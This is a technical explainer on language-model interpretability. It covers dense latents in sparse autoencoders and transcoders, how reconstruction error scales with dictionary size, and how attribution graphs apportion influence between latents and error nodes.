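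**Alphabet latents** raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a given letter. One for R is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. The test found 114 alphabet latents at layer 25, of which 21 are dense, making up 20% of the layer's dense latents. Others are for longer beginnings, such as "br", and are active on only 0.6% of tokens. A latent can therefore be dense because its property is broad, with no sharp boundary between dense latents and ordinary ones.

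**Meaningful words.** The researchers tried to predict when each latent is active, using about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English text with part-of-speech labels. The best predictor was whether the word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. It had an AUC of about 0.8 for many latents in early layers. For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUC is the average of its accuracy on tokens where the latent is active and its accuracy on tokens where it isn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

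One pair of dense latents, which point in opposite directions, reconstructs most of the top principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. The other dense latents lie mostly outside the top five components. Changing the SAE's size or L0 didn't remove the opposite pair or add many like it.

These classes cover fewer than half of all dense latents. Coverage seems to be best at the last layer, where the nullspace and alphabet classes together account for up to 60% of dense latents. Sun and colleagues also interpreted only one model's SAEs, with a single size and sparsity at each layer.

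The number of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. The researchers also measured the angles between the dense subspaces of different layers. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both. By contrast, subspaces of randomly chosen sparse latents were almost at right angles from one layer to the next. So dense directions last through many layers, but their role changes from carrying information about the token and its position to controlling the output.

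### Penalising dense latents

In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, tried to train SAEs without dense latents. Their starting point was that the usual JumpReLU penalty depends only on L0, the sum of the frequencies. One latent active on 40% of tokens costs exactly as much as 40 latents active on 1% each. They therefore added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency f:

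penalty = λ Σ f(1 + f/f₀)

The new term dominates at frequencies above the constant f₀. With f₀ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for the single latent and 40 × 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.44 for the 40 rarer ones together.

They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed nearly all the dense latents and left the frequencies of the others largely unchanged. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

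The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the scores. The usual average counts each latent once, so a hundred uninterpretable dense latents would hardly change the score of a dictionary this large, even if they made up a good part of what is active on every token. Smith and colleagues prefer to weight each latent by how often it fires. The SAEs did not clearly differ on the usual average. With the weighting, most SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose, but those with the new penalty became more interpretable at high L0, an improvement for which the researchers have no good explanation. Gated SAEs scored best at low L0.

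Smith and colleagues doubt whether removing dense latents is a good idea, because the penalty may just divide a dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. In the example above, replacing one latent with 40 pieces cuts the penalty by more than three-quarters without revealing anything new about the model. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the report that covers this work, made the stronger objection that if dense latents are the axes of a real dense subspace, dividing them moves the dictionary further from the model's own features, even if interpretability scores improve.

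The results from Gemma 2 2B support this objection for some classes. Dividing a latent for the letter B into "br", "bl" and so on gives units that are still readable, and SAEs already learn some of these. Position in a sentence seems harder to divide naturally. Nobody has checked whether the SAEs trained with the new penalty still represent position, and if so, how many latents they need. Slightly worse reconstruction could mean that they no longer capture part of the dense subspace, in which case the penalty has moved a known signal from the dictionary into the error.

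### Dense latents in transcoders

There is much less evidence on dense latents in transcoders. In the best source, the April 2025 note, Anthropic examined the ten densest latents of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents and found plausible interpretations for six. Many of the ten relate to simple properties of text, including content words, line breaks, commas and places where a sentence is unlikely to end. Anthropic was surprised to find any interpretable dense latents in such a large dictionary, which has enough latents to split a broad property into many narrower ones. The sample is tiny, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the findings as preliminary.

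The ten latents don't form opposite pairs. Of the two with the most clearly opposite meanings, one fires where a sentence is unlikely to end and the other fires where a sentence or clause could end. Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of only −0.14. The decoder directions of the latents for content words, line breaks and commas are somewhat similar, with cosine similarities of about 0.5.

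Anthropic's explanation is that the two kinds of dictionary solve different problems. An SAE has to reproduce a signed quantity v on both sides of its median. A transcoder only has to reproduce what the MLPs do with v:

- If an MLP writes v·d, the transcoder needs an opposite pair, as an SAE does.
- If the MLP writes something only when v is positive, one latent is enough.
- If the MLP writes |v|·d, the transcoder needs two latents that read opposite directions but write the same one.

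The lack of pairs therefore suggests that, in these ten cases at least, the MLPs aren't just copying a signed quantity from input to output. A skip transcoder's linear map could do that copying, so we should expect even fewer pairs there.

Another possible source of dense latents in transcoders is the MLP's own neurons, which are often active. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents that closely match a single neuron are, on average, active more than ten times as often as other latents. But few of these neuron-aligned latents can be dense. The layer 22 transcoder for Gemma 3 4B has roughly 23,600 of them, and they make up about 30 of the 47 latents active on an average token. Each is therefore active on about 0.13% of tokens on average, far below the 10% that would make it dense.

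### Strong directions and weak ones

Dense latents show that a model represents some quantities on most tokens, and that a few of these are strong enough for a sparse dictionary to use active latents on them. We can't infer from dense latents how many weaker quantities there are.

As with weakly active neurons, a sparse dictionary leaves weak directions in its reconstruction error, even if together they add up to more than the strong ones. So a model with ten strong, always-present directions and a thousand weak ones could produce exactly the same dense latents as a model with only the ten strong ones.

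In the retraining experiment, the new SAE could use as many active latents as the original one and no longer needed any for the strongest dense directions. If a large group of always-present directions were only slightly weaker, the new SAE should have learned dense latents for them, but it learned very few. So the strength of dense directions probably falls off quickly after the first hundred or so latents at this layer. This experiment would have missed much weaker directions too.

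Dense directions in the residual stream also don't necessarily come from the MLPs. A dense subspace that stays nearly the same from layer 10 to layer 22 could be information that an earlier layer wrote once and the stream carried forward. To look for weak, always-present parts of an MLP's output, researchers could train transcoders for the same MLP with steadily higher L0 and check whether most of the extra activations come from new dense latents. If they did, the MLP's output would contain weaker dense directions that the transcoders with lower L0 had left in the error.

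## Does a larger dictionary shrink the error?

Adding latents to a dictionary reduces its error, but each doubling helps less than the one before. If larger dictionaries would eventually eliminate the error, it probably consists mostly of features the current dictionary has not yet learned. If the error would instead level off above zero, sparse dictionaries of any practical size would miss something, possibly a dense component.

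Comparing the error of dictionaries of different sizes only makes sense at a fixed L0. Any dictionary can reach a low error by activating enough latents on every token, but then it is no longer sparse.

### The scaling law and its floor

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. They fitted a formula to the FVU that remained once training had converged:

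L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

Here n is the number of latents and k is the number active on each token.

- A(k) · n^(−α(k)) is the reducible error, which shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. The exponent α(k) sets how fast it shrinks, and A(k) sets its overall size.
- B(k) is the floor, which does not depend on n.

In a made-up example, the reducible error is 0.20, the exponent is 0.26 and the floor is 0.10, so the total error is 0.30. A dictionary 64 times as large multiplies the reducible error by 64^(−0.26), or about 0.34, which lowers it to about 0.07 and the total to about 0.17. Another 64-fold increase lowers the total only to about 0.12. With no floor and the same exponent, these two increases would lower an error of 0.30 to about 0.10 and then 0.03.

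For GPT-4, the fitted terms are approximately

A(k) = 0.61 k^0.26

α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

B(k) = 0.27 k^(−0.085)

With more active latents, the error falls faster as the dictionary grows, and its floor is lower. The table shows the formula's values for 50 active latents. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents, so the last row is an extrapolation.

| Latents | Reducible error | Floor | Total FVU |
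|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 1 million | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 16 million | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1 billion | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

At 16 million latents, the floor already makes up about 70% of the error.

The floor also falls slowly as k rises, from 0.19 at k = 50 to 0.18 at k = 100. If the floor came from a few dozen fairly strong features that did not fit within the limit of 50, doubling the limit should remove most of it. The slow decline fits better with something spread over many directions. This is weak evidence, though, because the law holds only for small k and the formula makes the floor a power of k.

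### Why Gao and colleagues added a floor

At first, Gao and colleagues saw no obvious reason for the error to have a floor, but their fits were substantially worse without one. They suggest that activations contain components with varying degrees of structure, and that the error on less structured components falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. At the extreme, some of the activation could be pure Gaussian noise.

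When SAEs were trained on random 768-dimensional noise, with 32 latents active, their error fell as a power of dictionary size with an exponent of only 0.04. The exponent was about 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small, which also have 768 dimensions. At these rates, a 64-fold larger dictionary would cut the error by 66% on GPT-2 small but by only 15% on noise. Halving the error would take about 14 times as many latents on GPT-2 small and more than 30 million times as many on noise.

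Even on pure noise, the error has no true floor, because it keeps falling extremely slowly as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues also note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct any vector with a single active latent, because it would have a latent for every possible direction. In principle, the error can therefore reach zero at any L0, whatever the activations contain. A fitted floor shows only that part of the error falls too slowly to distinguish from a constant over the sizes tested, so a larger dictionary might still capture it.

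### Curved activations can produce a floor without noise

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, propose a different explanation. They treat a layer's activations as points on a curved surface in a high-dimensional space. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its curvature is how quickly it bends away from a flat patch.

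The circle of weekdays mentioned earlier is a one-dimensional curved surface. If an SAE can use only one latent for it, it can place latents around the circle and activate the nearest one. Doubling the number of latents halves the gaps between them, which divides the squared error by about four. On a surface with d dimensions, the squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/d), where n is the number of latents. With 20 dimensions, it falls as n^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many latents.

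An SAE with several active latents can do better by combining them into a flat patch, but the surface still bends away from the patch. Zaher and colleagues tested how much this matters using 150 artificial surfaces with 4 to 16 dimensions, placed in a 128-dimensional space. Each point was the sum of a flat part and a bending part:

x(z) = Uz + (a/√m) Σ vⱼ cos(wⱼ·z + φⱼ)

Here z gives the point's position on the surface, U places it in a flat subspace, and the m cosine terms bend the surface in random directions vⱼ. The number a sets how strongly the surface bends, and the 13 surfaces with a = 0 are exactly flat. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on each surface, with 32 active latents and 256 to 4,096 in total. The table shows how much of the variation between curved surfaces each property explained.

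| | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the error falls with size | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error left at 4,096 latents | 23% | 51% | 76% |

The surface's dimension therefore mostly determined how fast the error fell, and its curvature mostly determined how much error remained in the largest SAE. On the flat surfaces, the remaining error was below 0.002%.

These figures leave out surfaces with six or fewer dimensions because 32 active latents are enough to capture their curvature. Near any point, a d-dimensional surface needs d directions for its flat approximation and up to d(d + 1)/2 more for its curvature, which gives a total of up to 27 directions for six dimensions and 35 for seven.

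A floor of this kind can arise without noise or any other separate dense component. The artificial data contain no noise, and at most 16 numbers determine each point. For an SAE, however, the bending part is much like a dense component, because it is present at nearly every point and spreads over many directions. A method that could follow the curve could describe the bending part compactly, which is impossible for noise.

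Zaher and colleagues also argue that the error from curvature would remain even with infinitely many latents, because a fixed number of active latents can only cover a flat subspace. That seems too strong, because a dictionary can use a different subspace for each activation, and with enough latents, one of those subspaces will pass arbitrarily close to the activation. In their conclusion, they say more cautiously that larger dictionaries reduce the error only slowly over the sizes they could train.

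#### The same pattern in Gemma 2

Zaher and colleagues then looked for these effects in 844 of Google's JumpReLU SAEs, covering the residual stream at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers have SAEs in only two common sizes, which is too few to fit a floor, so the researchers fitted a power law alone at those layers. If the error has a floor, this fit underestimates the exponent. In the illustration above, the drop from 0.30 to 0.17 would give an exponent of 0.14 instead of the true 0.26.

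These apparent exponents were lower at layers where the researchers measured more curvature. Many properties change smoothly with depth, so this could easily be a coincidence. To check, they withheld whole blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the remaining layers. Dimension and curvature together predicted 83% of the variation in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model, while no formula based on depth alone predicted more than 18%.

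Three layers in each model have SAEs in enough sizes to fit a floor. In the 2B model, the exponent of the reducible error was almost the same at all three layers, at 0.38 to 0.40, but the apparent exponent fell from 0.23 at the least curved layer to 0.12 at the most curved. These exponents imply that the floor makes up roughly a third of a 16,000-latent SAE's error at the least curved layer and nearly two-thirds at the most curved. So error seems to fall more slowly at the more curved layers because their floors are higher. In both models, the order of the three floors matched the order of the layers' curvature and dimension. Random orders would match in both models about one time in 36, so this is suggestive at best.

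The floors may also be too high because the largest SAEs needed more training. Google trained its million-latent SAEs on 16 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grows as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. By that rule, Google's SAEs would have needed about 60 billion tokens. Undertraining a large SAE raises its error, which makes the curve level off too early.

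The curvature measure raises a more serious problem for our question. For each activation, Zaher and colleagues find the set of directions that captures the most variation among its 30 nearest neighbours, then measure the share of variation that lies outside it. The number of directions is the layer's typical local dimension, which is about 15 to 26 at the six layers with fitted floors. They repeat this for the 200 nearest neighbours and count any increase in that share as curvature.

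But 30 neighbours can differ from a point in at most 30 directions, so 20 directions will cover most of their variation, whatever its shape. In a flat cloud of noise with thousands of dimensions, 200 neighbours would spread over about 200 directions, so 20 would cover much less of the variation and the cloud would seem curved. The study's other curvature measure, which compares the flat patches fitted at neighbouring points, has a similar weakness, since noise would tilt each patch differently. The artificial experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set the curvature. But in Gemma, some of the measured curvature could come from a dense component.

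### Which error remains as SAEs grow

Engels and colleagues measured how each part of the error changes with dictionary size in the same family of residual-stream SAEs. At a fixed L0, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but it fell somewhat with size at the four other layers they examined, two in each model. They caution that the decline is hard to confirm because these four layers have few SAEs to compare.

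For layer 20, they extrapolated the nonlinear FVU to much larger SAEs as a constant. They also fitted the total FVU with a power law that levels off at a value above that constant. If both trends continued, some linear error would remain however large the SAE became. In their model of the error, the final gap between the two curves is an estimate of the dense component.

Engels and colleagues say that the flat line is an assumption. The SAEs at this layer range from about 16,000 to a million latents, and the trend may not continue beyond that. The nonlinear FVU is what remains after the best linear correction, so it can't exceed the total FVU. If the total FVU fell below the flat line, the nonlinear FVU would have to fall too. The line can therefore stay flat as dictionaries keep growing only if the total FVU has a floor, which the extrapolation is partly meant to show.

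Still, the line did not mathematically have to be flat over the range tested. In the random-vector model described earlier, the nonlinear FVU equals f(1 − f), where f is the share of variance that the SAE captures. If the total FVU fell from 0.30 to 0.20, the nonlinear FVU would fall from 0.21 to 0.16. The measured values instead stayed roughly level. As those SAEs grew, their outputs captured more of the variance without becoming closer to a linear function of the input.

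#### The same tokens stay difficult

Engels and colleagues also tested, for each pair of layer 20 SAEs with an L0 of about 60, how well the smaller SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a constant, predicted the larger SAE's squared error. The predictions were good, and although they got worse as the difference in size grew, they stayed fairly accurate. So large SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones.

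In a sample of tokens, the linear error shrank as the SAEs grew, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same on each token. Adding the size of the smaller SAE's nonlinear error as a predictor reduced the unexplained part of the larger SAE's error by up to 5%.

Engels and colleagues explain this by supposing that the dense component and the introduced error hardly change with size and make up most of a large SAE's error. But the same tokens could also stay difficult without a dense component, because a token with one missing rare feature may well have others. A passage about a small town's streets and shops could contain dozens, and a dictionary with a million latents might have learned only a few of them. A larger SAE could then gain latents for rare features without the sharp drops in error on a few tokens that would make the predictions worse. Some tokens may also have more active features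 than the L0 allows for, which would keep them difficult too.

### Larger transcoders

Much less is known about how a transcoder's error changes with size. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million latents on their 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained the larger ones for more steps. The table describes the largest transcoder for each model, with the error averaged over layers.

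| Model | Latents in all layers | Active per token (L0) | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The error fell as the dictionary grew in both models, while L0 stayed roughly constant in the 18-layer model and fell in Haiku. However, Haiku's error was nearly twice as large, even though it had three times as many latents and more than twice as many active ones. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern for SAEs on models from the GPT-4 family. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

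Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to dictionaries that are too small to have a latent for every concept the model represents. This is plausible, but the table can't show how much of the error it explains, because it includes only one dictionary size for each model and so doesn't show how much error would remain however large the dictionary was. The graph scores they calculated from these transcoders also improved with size, with diminishing returns.

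#### Do larger transcoders find more of the same latents?

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested what a transcoder gains from its extra latents. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active latents and between about 32,000 and a million latents in total. The two transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. If a latent represents something real in the MLP, both transcoders should learn it. They counted a latent as shared if the other transcoder had one whose encoder and decoder directions had cosine similarities above 0.7 with its own.

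| Latents | Shared | Shared, close to a neuron | Shared, not close to a neuron | Activations from shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 | 13.7% |

A transcoder about 32 times as large had only 2.2 times as many shared latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that 22,000 is close to the 20,480 units they get by counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They therefore see little reason to expect larger transcoders to find many more stable latents.

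The column for shared latents that don't match a neuron, calculated by subtracting their figures, is more encouraging. The number of these latents increased fivefold and was still increasing at the largest size. Each was active on about 0.18% of tokens on average in the smallest transcoders and about 0.018% in the largest, as we should expect if larger dictionaries keep finding rarer features.

But at a million latents, about 86% of activations came from latents that only one of the two transcoders learned. Short training could explain some of this. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, trained for 15,000 steps, latents that didn't match a neuron often stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. If two transcoders start with different random directions and their latents barely move, those latents won't match. In JumpReLU transcoders, most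 of the latents in use moved much further, and many that didn't match a neuron still recurred across seeds.

A dense component or a curved surface would also make training runs disagree. There are many equally good ways to place latents on a large curved surface, or to choose directions for approximating noise, so each run would probably find a different one. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations from short training.

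### Too few latents, or an error that resists size?

One position is that dictionaries are still too small for the enormous number of rare concepts in a model, so larger ones should keep reducing the error. Another is that part of the error comes from a dense component or from curved features, and will barely shrink however many latents researchers add.

| | If rare features are missing | If part of the error resists size |
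|---|---|---|
| Error at a fixed L0 | Keeps falling | Levels off |
| Tokens that improve | Large gains where new latents capture a rare feature | Small gains, with the same tokens staying difficult |
| New latents | Rare, specific and similar in every training run | Often different in each training run |
| Dictionary trained on one subject | Much lower error on that subject | Little improvement |

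Rare features can explain why the reducible error falls so slowly. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 16,000 to 65,000 latents on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B and ranked the latents by how often they were active. In the middle of the ranking, the frequency of the latent at rank i fell roughly as i^(−1.0) to i^(−1.2). If the model's features followed the steeper law and were equally strong, those beyond the first n would contribute an error proportional to n^(−0.2). This rate of decline is close to that for GPT-4 with 50 active latents, where the exponent is 0.18.

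The same calculation gives no floor, because the error from rare features keeps falling at the same rate. The least active latents in these SAEs were even rarer than the power law predicts. If features behaved the same way, the error would fall faster at large dictionary sizes. But the rarest latents may just be the ones that received the least training.

The evidence for missing features is strongest on specialised text, as with the medical SAEs described earlier. Transcoders also capture some rare patterns that neurons don't. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for the transcoder latent and the neuron that responded best. The example that activated the latent most strongly contained the phrase in 76% of cases, compared with almost none for the neuron. The researchers are unsure, however, whether the original model represents these phrases as features.

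The evidence that some error remains as dictionaries grow comes mainly from the fitted floors and from the tokens that stay difficult to reconstruct. Zaher and colleagues compared the formula with a floor against three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws, and found that it gave the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity at five of the six layers. Undertrained SAEs could still account for some of the remaining error. Both positions are probably partly right for the residual stream, with rare features causing much of the decline in error and something else causing most of the part that looks constant.

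The two causes can also make each other worse. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), model an SAE as dividing its latents between many features, some of them curved or multidimensional, and ask whether this could make SAEs scale badly. Suppose a common curved feature is present on 10% of tokens, and 100 more latents would reduce its squared error from 0.20 to 0.19. The average error per token would fall by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Using the same latents for 100 rare features, each with a squared length of 1 and present on one token in 100,000, would reduce it by the same amount. If the rare features were any rarer, training would favour the common one. A larger dictionary could then use most of its new latents to represent ever finer pieces of features it already covers, leaving rare concepts in the error even though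 it has enough latents to represent them.

Researchers could test directly whether weak neurons cause an error floor in MLP layers. They would train transcoders of several sizes to convergence on an ordinary MLP, all at the same L0. They would then repeat this on the same MLP, keeping only the few hundred strongest neurons on each token and setting the rest to their average activations. If the floor came from weak, widely spread computation, it should be much lower in the repeat. If it stayed about the same, the cause would more likely be curvature or the limit on active latents.

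## How much of a circuit graph's influence comes from error nodes?

The FVU measures how large a dictionary's error is, not how much the rest of the model relies on it. Even a small error may contain information that the answer depends on, and a large one may lie in directions that no later layer uses. Attribution graphs allow a rough comparison between the influence of the error and that of the latents. Each graph traces how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt, with separate nodes for the error.

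In a published example based on a single prompt, 39% of the influence on the output started in error nodes when the latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, and 63% when they came from ordinary transcoders. These figures depend on the number of steps in the graph as well as on how much the dictionary misses.

### How an attribution graph works

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph for one prompt in four steps:

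1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one), the factors it uses to normalise the residual stream, and the output of every MLP.
2. They replace every MLP with transcoder latents.
3. They calculate the transcoder's error at each layer and token and add it back as a fixed vector.
4. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

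Because of step 3, the altered model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The outputs would match even if the transcoder had no latents and its error were almost the whole MLP output, so the match isn't evidence of a good transcoder.

Step 4 makes the effect of one node on another linear. The edge from a latent s to a later latent t has the weight

edge(s → t) = aₛ (dₛᵀ J eₜ)

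Here aₛ is the earlier latent's strength, dₛ is its decoder direction, and eₜ is the later latent's encoder direction. The matrix J carries a vector forward through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. A cross-layer latent has one such term for each layer it writes to before t reads the stream. For an error node, the error vector ε takes the place of the latent's output:

edge(ε → t) = εᵀ J eₜ

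The graph runs from the embeddings of the prompt's tokens to the most likely next tokens. The edges into a latent sum to its input before the threshold, apart from any learned offset.

A small error can have a large effect on a later latent. In the four-number example from the beginning, latent A wrote (3, 4, 0, 0), latent B wrote (0, 0, 2, 0), and the error was (0, 0, 1, 1). Suppose a later latent reads the direction (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). It gets 0 from latent A, 1.2 from latent B and 1.4 from the error. The error supplies 54% of this latent's input, although the FVU was only 0.057.

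Marks, Rager and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), and Shabalin and Piotrowski credit them with introducing linear attribution that holds the reconstruction error constant. Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits through transcoders the same year, but without error nodes. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues combined transcoders with fixed reconstruction errors, so their error nodes represent missing MLP computation.

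In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used such graphs to trace why the open model Qwen 3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". They found latents for "accountant" that strengthen other latents promoting "an", so the model appears to choose the noun before it writes the article. Their graphs use a separate transcoder for each layer.

### From edges to influence

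Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To summarise the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight, then scale the weights so that those entering each node sum to 1. The resulting matrix A has a row for each target and a column for each source, and each entry is the share of the target's direct input that comes from that source.

The entries of A² give the influence that travels along paths of two edges, those of A³ along paths of three, and so on. Adding them all up gives the influence matrix:

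B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forwards through the model. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output token's row of B. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, the researchers average their rows, weighting each row by the probability the model gives its token.

Take a small graph with two latents, F1 and F2:

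- The output takes 0.8 of its input from F2 and 0.2 from an error node.
- F2 takes 0.7 from F1 and 0.3 from another error node.
- F1 takes all of its input from the prompt.

F2 has an influence of 0.8 on the output, and F1 has 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. All of F1's influence goes back to the prompt, so the prompt also has 0.56. The error node feeding the output has 0.2, and the error node feeding F2 has 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. In total, 0.56 of the influence comes from the prompt and 0.44 comes from error nodes.

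The replacement score is the share of influence that reaches back to the prompt, here 0.56. The completeness score is based on each node's direct inputs. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes it as the fraction of incoming edges that come from explained nodes, weighted by influence on the output. For a whole graph, every node except the errors counts as explained. The output's weight is its probability, which is 1 in this example.

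| Node | Influence on the output | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| F2 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| F1 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Total | 2.36 | | 1.92 |

The completeness score is 1.92/2.36, or about 0.81. It is much higher than the replacement score because errors enter at more than one point and their effects accumulate along the path.

These definitions imply an exact relationship between the two scores:

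1 − replacement = (1 − completeness) × T

The total influence in the table, T = 2.36, is the average number of steps in a random walk backwards from the output. At each step, the walk chooses a source with probability equal to its share, and it stops when it reaches the prompt or an error node. In this graph, the walk takes one step with probability 0.2, two with probability 0.24 and three with probability 0.56, which averages 2.36.

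### Similar completeness, different replacement

Ameisen and colleagues published both scores for two graphs of their 18-layer model. One graph used a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents, and the other used per-layer transcoders with 10 million latents in total. The bottom row of the table is calculated from the relationship above.

| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
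| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Influence that starts in errors | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Average steps back to the prompt or an error | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Each column gives the scores for a single graph, and all the graphs use the same prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues offer these graphs as representative examples. They also averaged both scores over 260 short passages of ordinary text. There too, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders gave the biggest improvement, and adding latents gave large but diminishing gains. The researchers kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly, so the averages don't cover the model's mistakes.

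The two completeness scores are almost equal, so the per-layer transcoders miss only slightly more at each step. Their replacement score is much lower mainly because their paths are longer. For another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones. If every step kept the same share of influence, the replacement scores would be about

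0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40

These values are close to the actual scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The calculation is rough because it combines scores from one prompt with path lengths from another and assumes that errors enter evenly along each path.

The calculated step counts lead to the same conclusion without mixing prompts. The per-layer graph loses about 10% more influence to errors at each step, but it has nearly 50% more steps. The calculated counts are lower than the reported path lengths partly because they include walks that end early at an error.

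Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths by replacing several latents with one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven in which every latent represented Copenhagen and strengthened the next. The cross-layer graph replaced them all with latents in layer 1. Errors can enter at more points along a longer path, even if all its latents represent the same thing. The replacement score is therefore a poor measure of how much of a typical MLP's computation a dictionary misses, and completeness is a somewhat better one.

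#### Weak influence that the dictionary does capture

Most graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges with the least influence. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as error nodes.

Completeness scores have been reported for one graph at several levels of pruning. Its prompt is "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

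| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The 27 most influential nodes give a score of 0.58, or about 0.02 each. Going from 55 nodes to 236 adds only 0.17, or about 0.001 for each extra node. So even among the latents the transcoder found, influence has a long tail of small contributions. The default graph doesn't show this tail, but the dictionary has captured it, so it isn't dark matter.

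### Scores for open models

Several groups have since built versions of the method. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, lists an open library called Circuit Tracer, another from the research group EleutherAI, and an internal version at the company Goodfire. Shabalin and Piotrowski used Circuit Tracer to score nine sets of per-layer transcoders. For each set, they generated up to 200 graphs from prompts of 8 to 20 tokens that the model completed correctly but not too easily.

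| Model | Median replacement score | Influence that starts in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In both the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, the score falls as the model grows. Larger models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, as described in the previous section. They also have more layers, so their paths may be longer. Completeness scores for the same graphs would help separate these explanations.

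Comparisons between families are less reliable because the transcoders differ in size and training. Those for Gemma 2 2B are skip transcoders, which include a linear map that can carry influence between nodes without being a node itself. The map could therefore raise the replacement score even though nobody has interpreted it.

Scores for open cross-layer transcoders are higher. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B together. It also shows one GPT-2 graph, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', with a replacement score of 0.77.

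Their transcoders leave 20% to 30% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, yet errors supply only about 5% of the weighted input. In Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder had a normalised error of about 11.5%, but errors supplied 20% of the weighted input in the "telephone" graph. The models and prompts differ, but these figures suggest that the size of the error doesn't predict its influence.

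Training for influence directly is not easy either. Draye and colleagues tried optimising the replacement score but found the results unstable and noisy, so they train on reconstruction error instead.

### Graphs made from neurons

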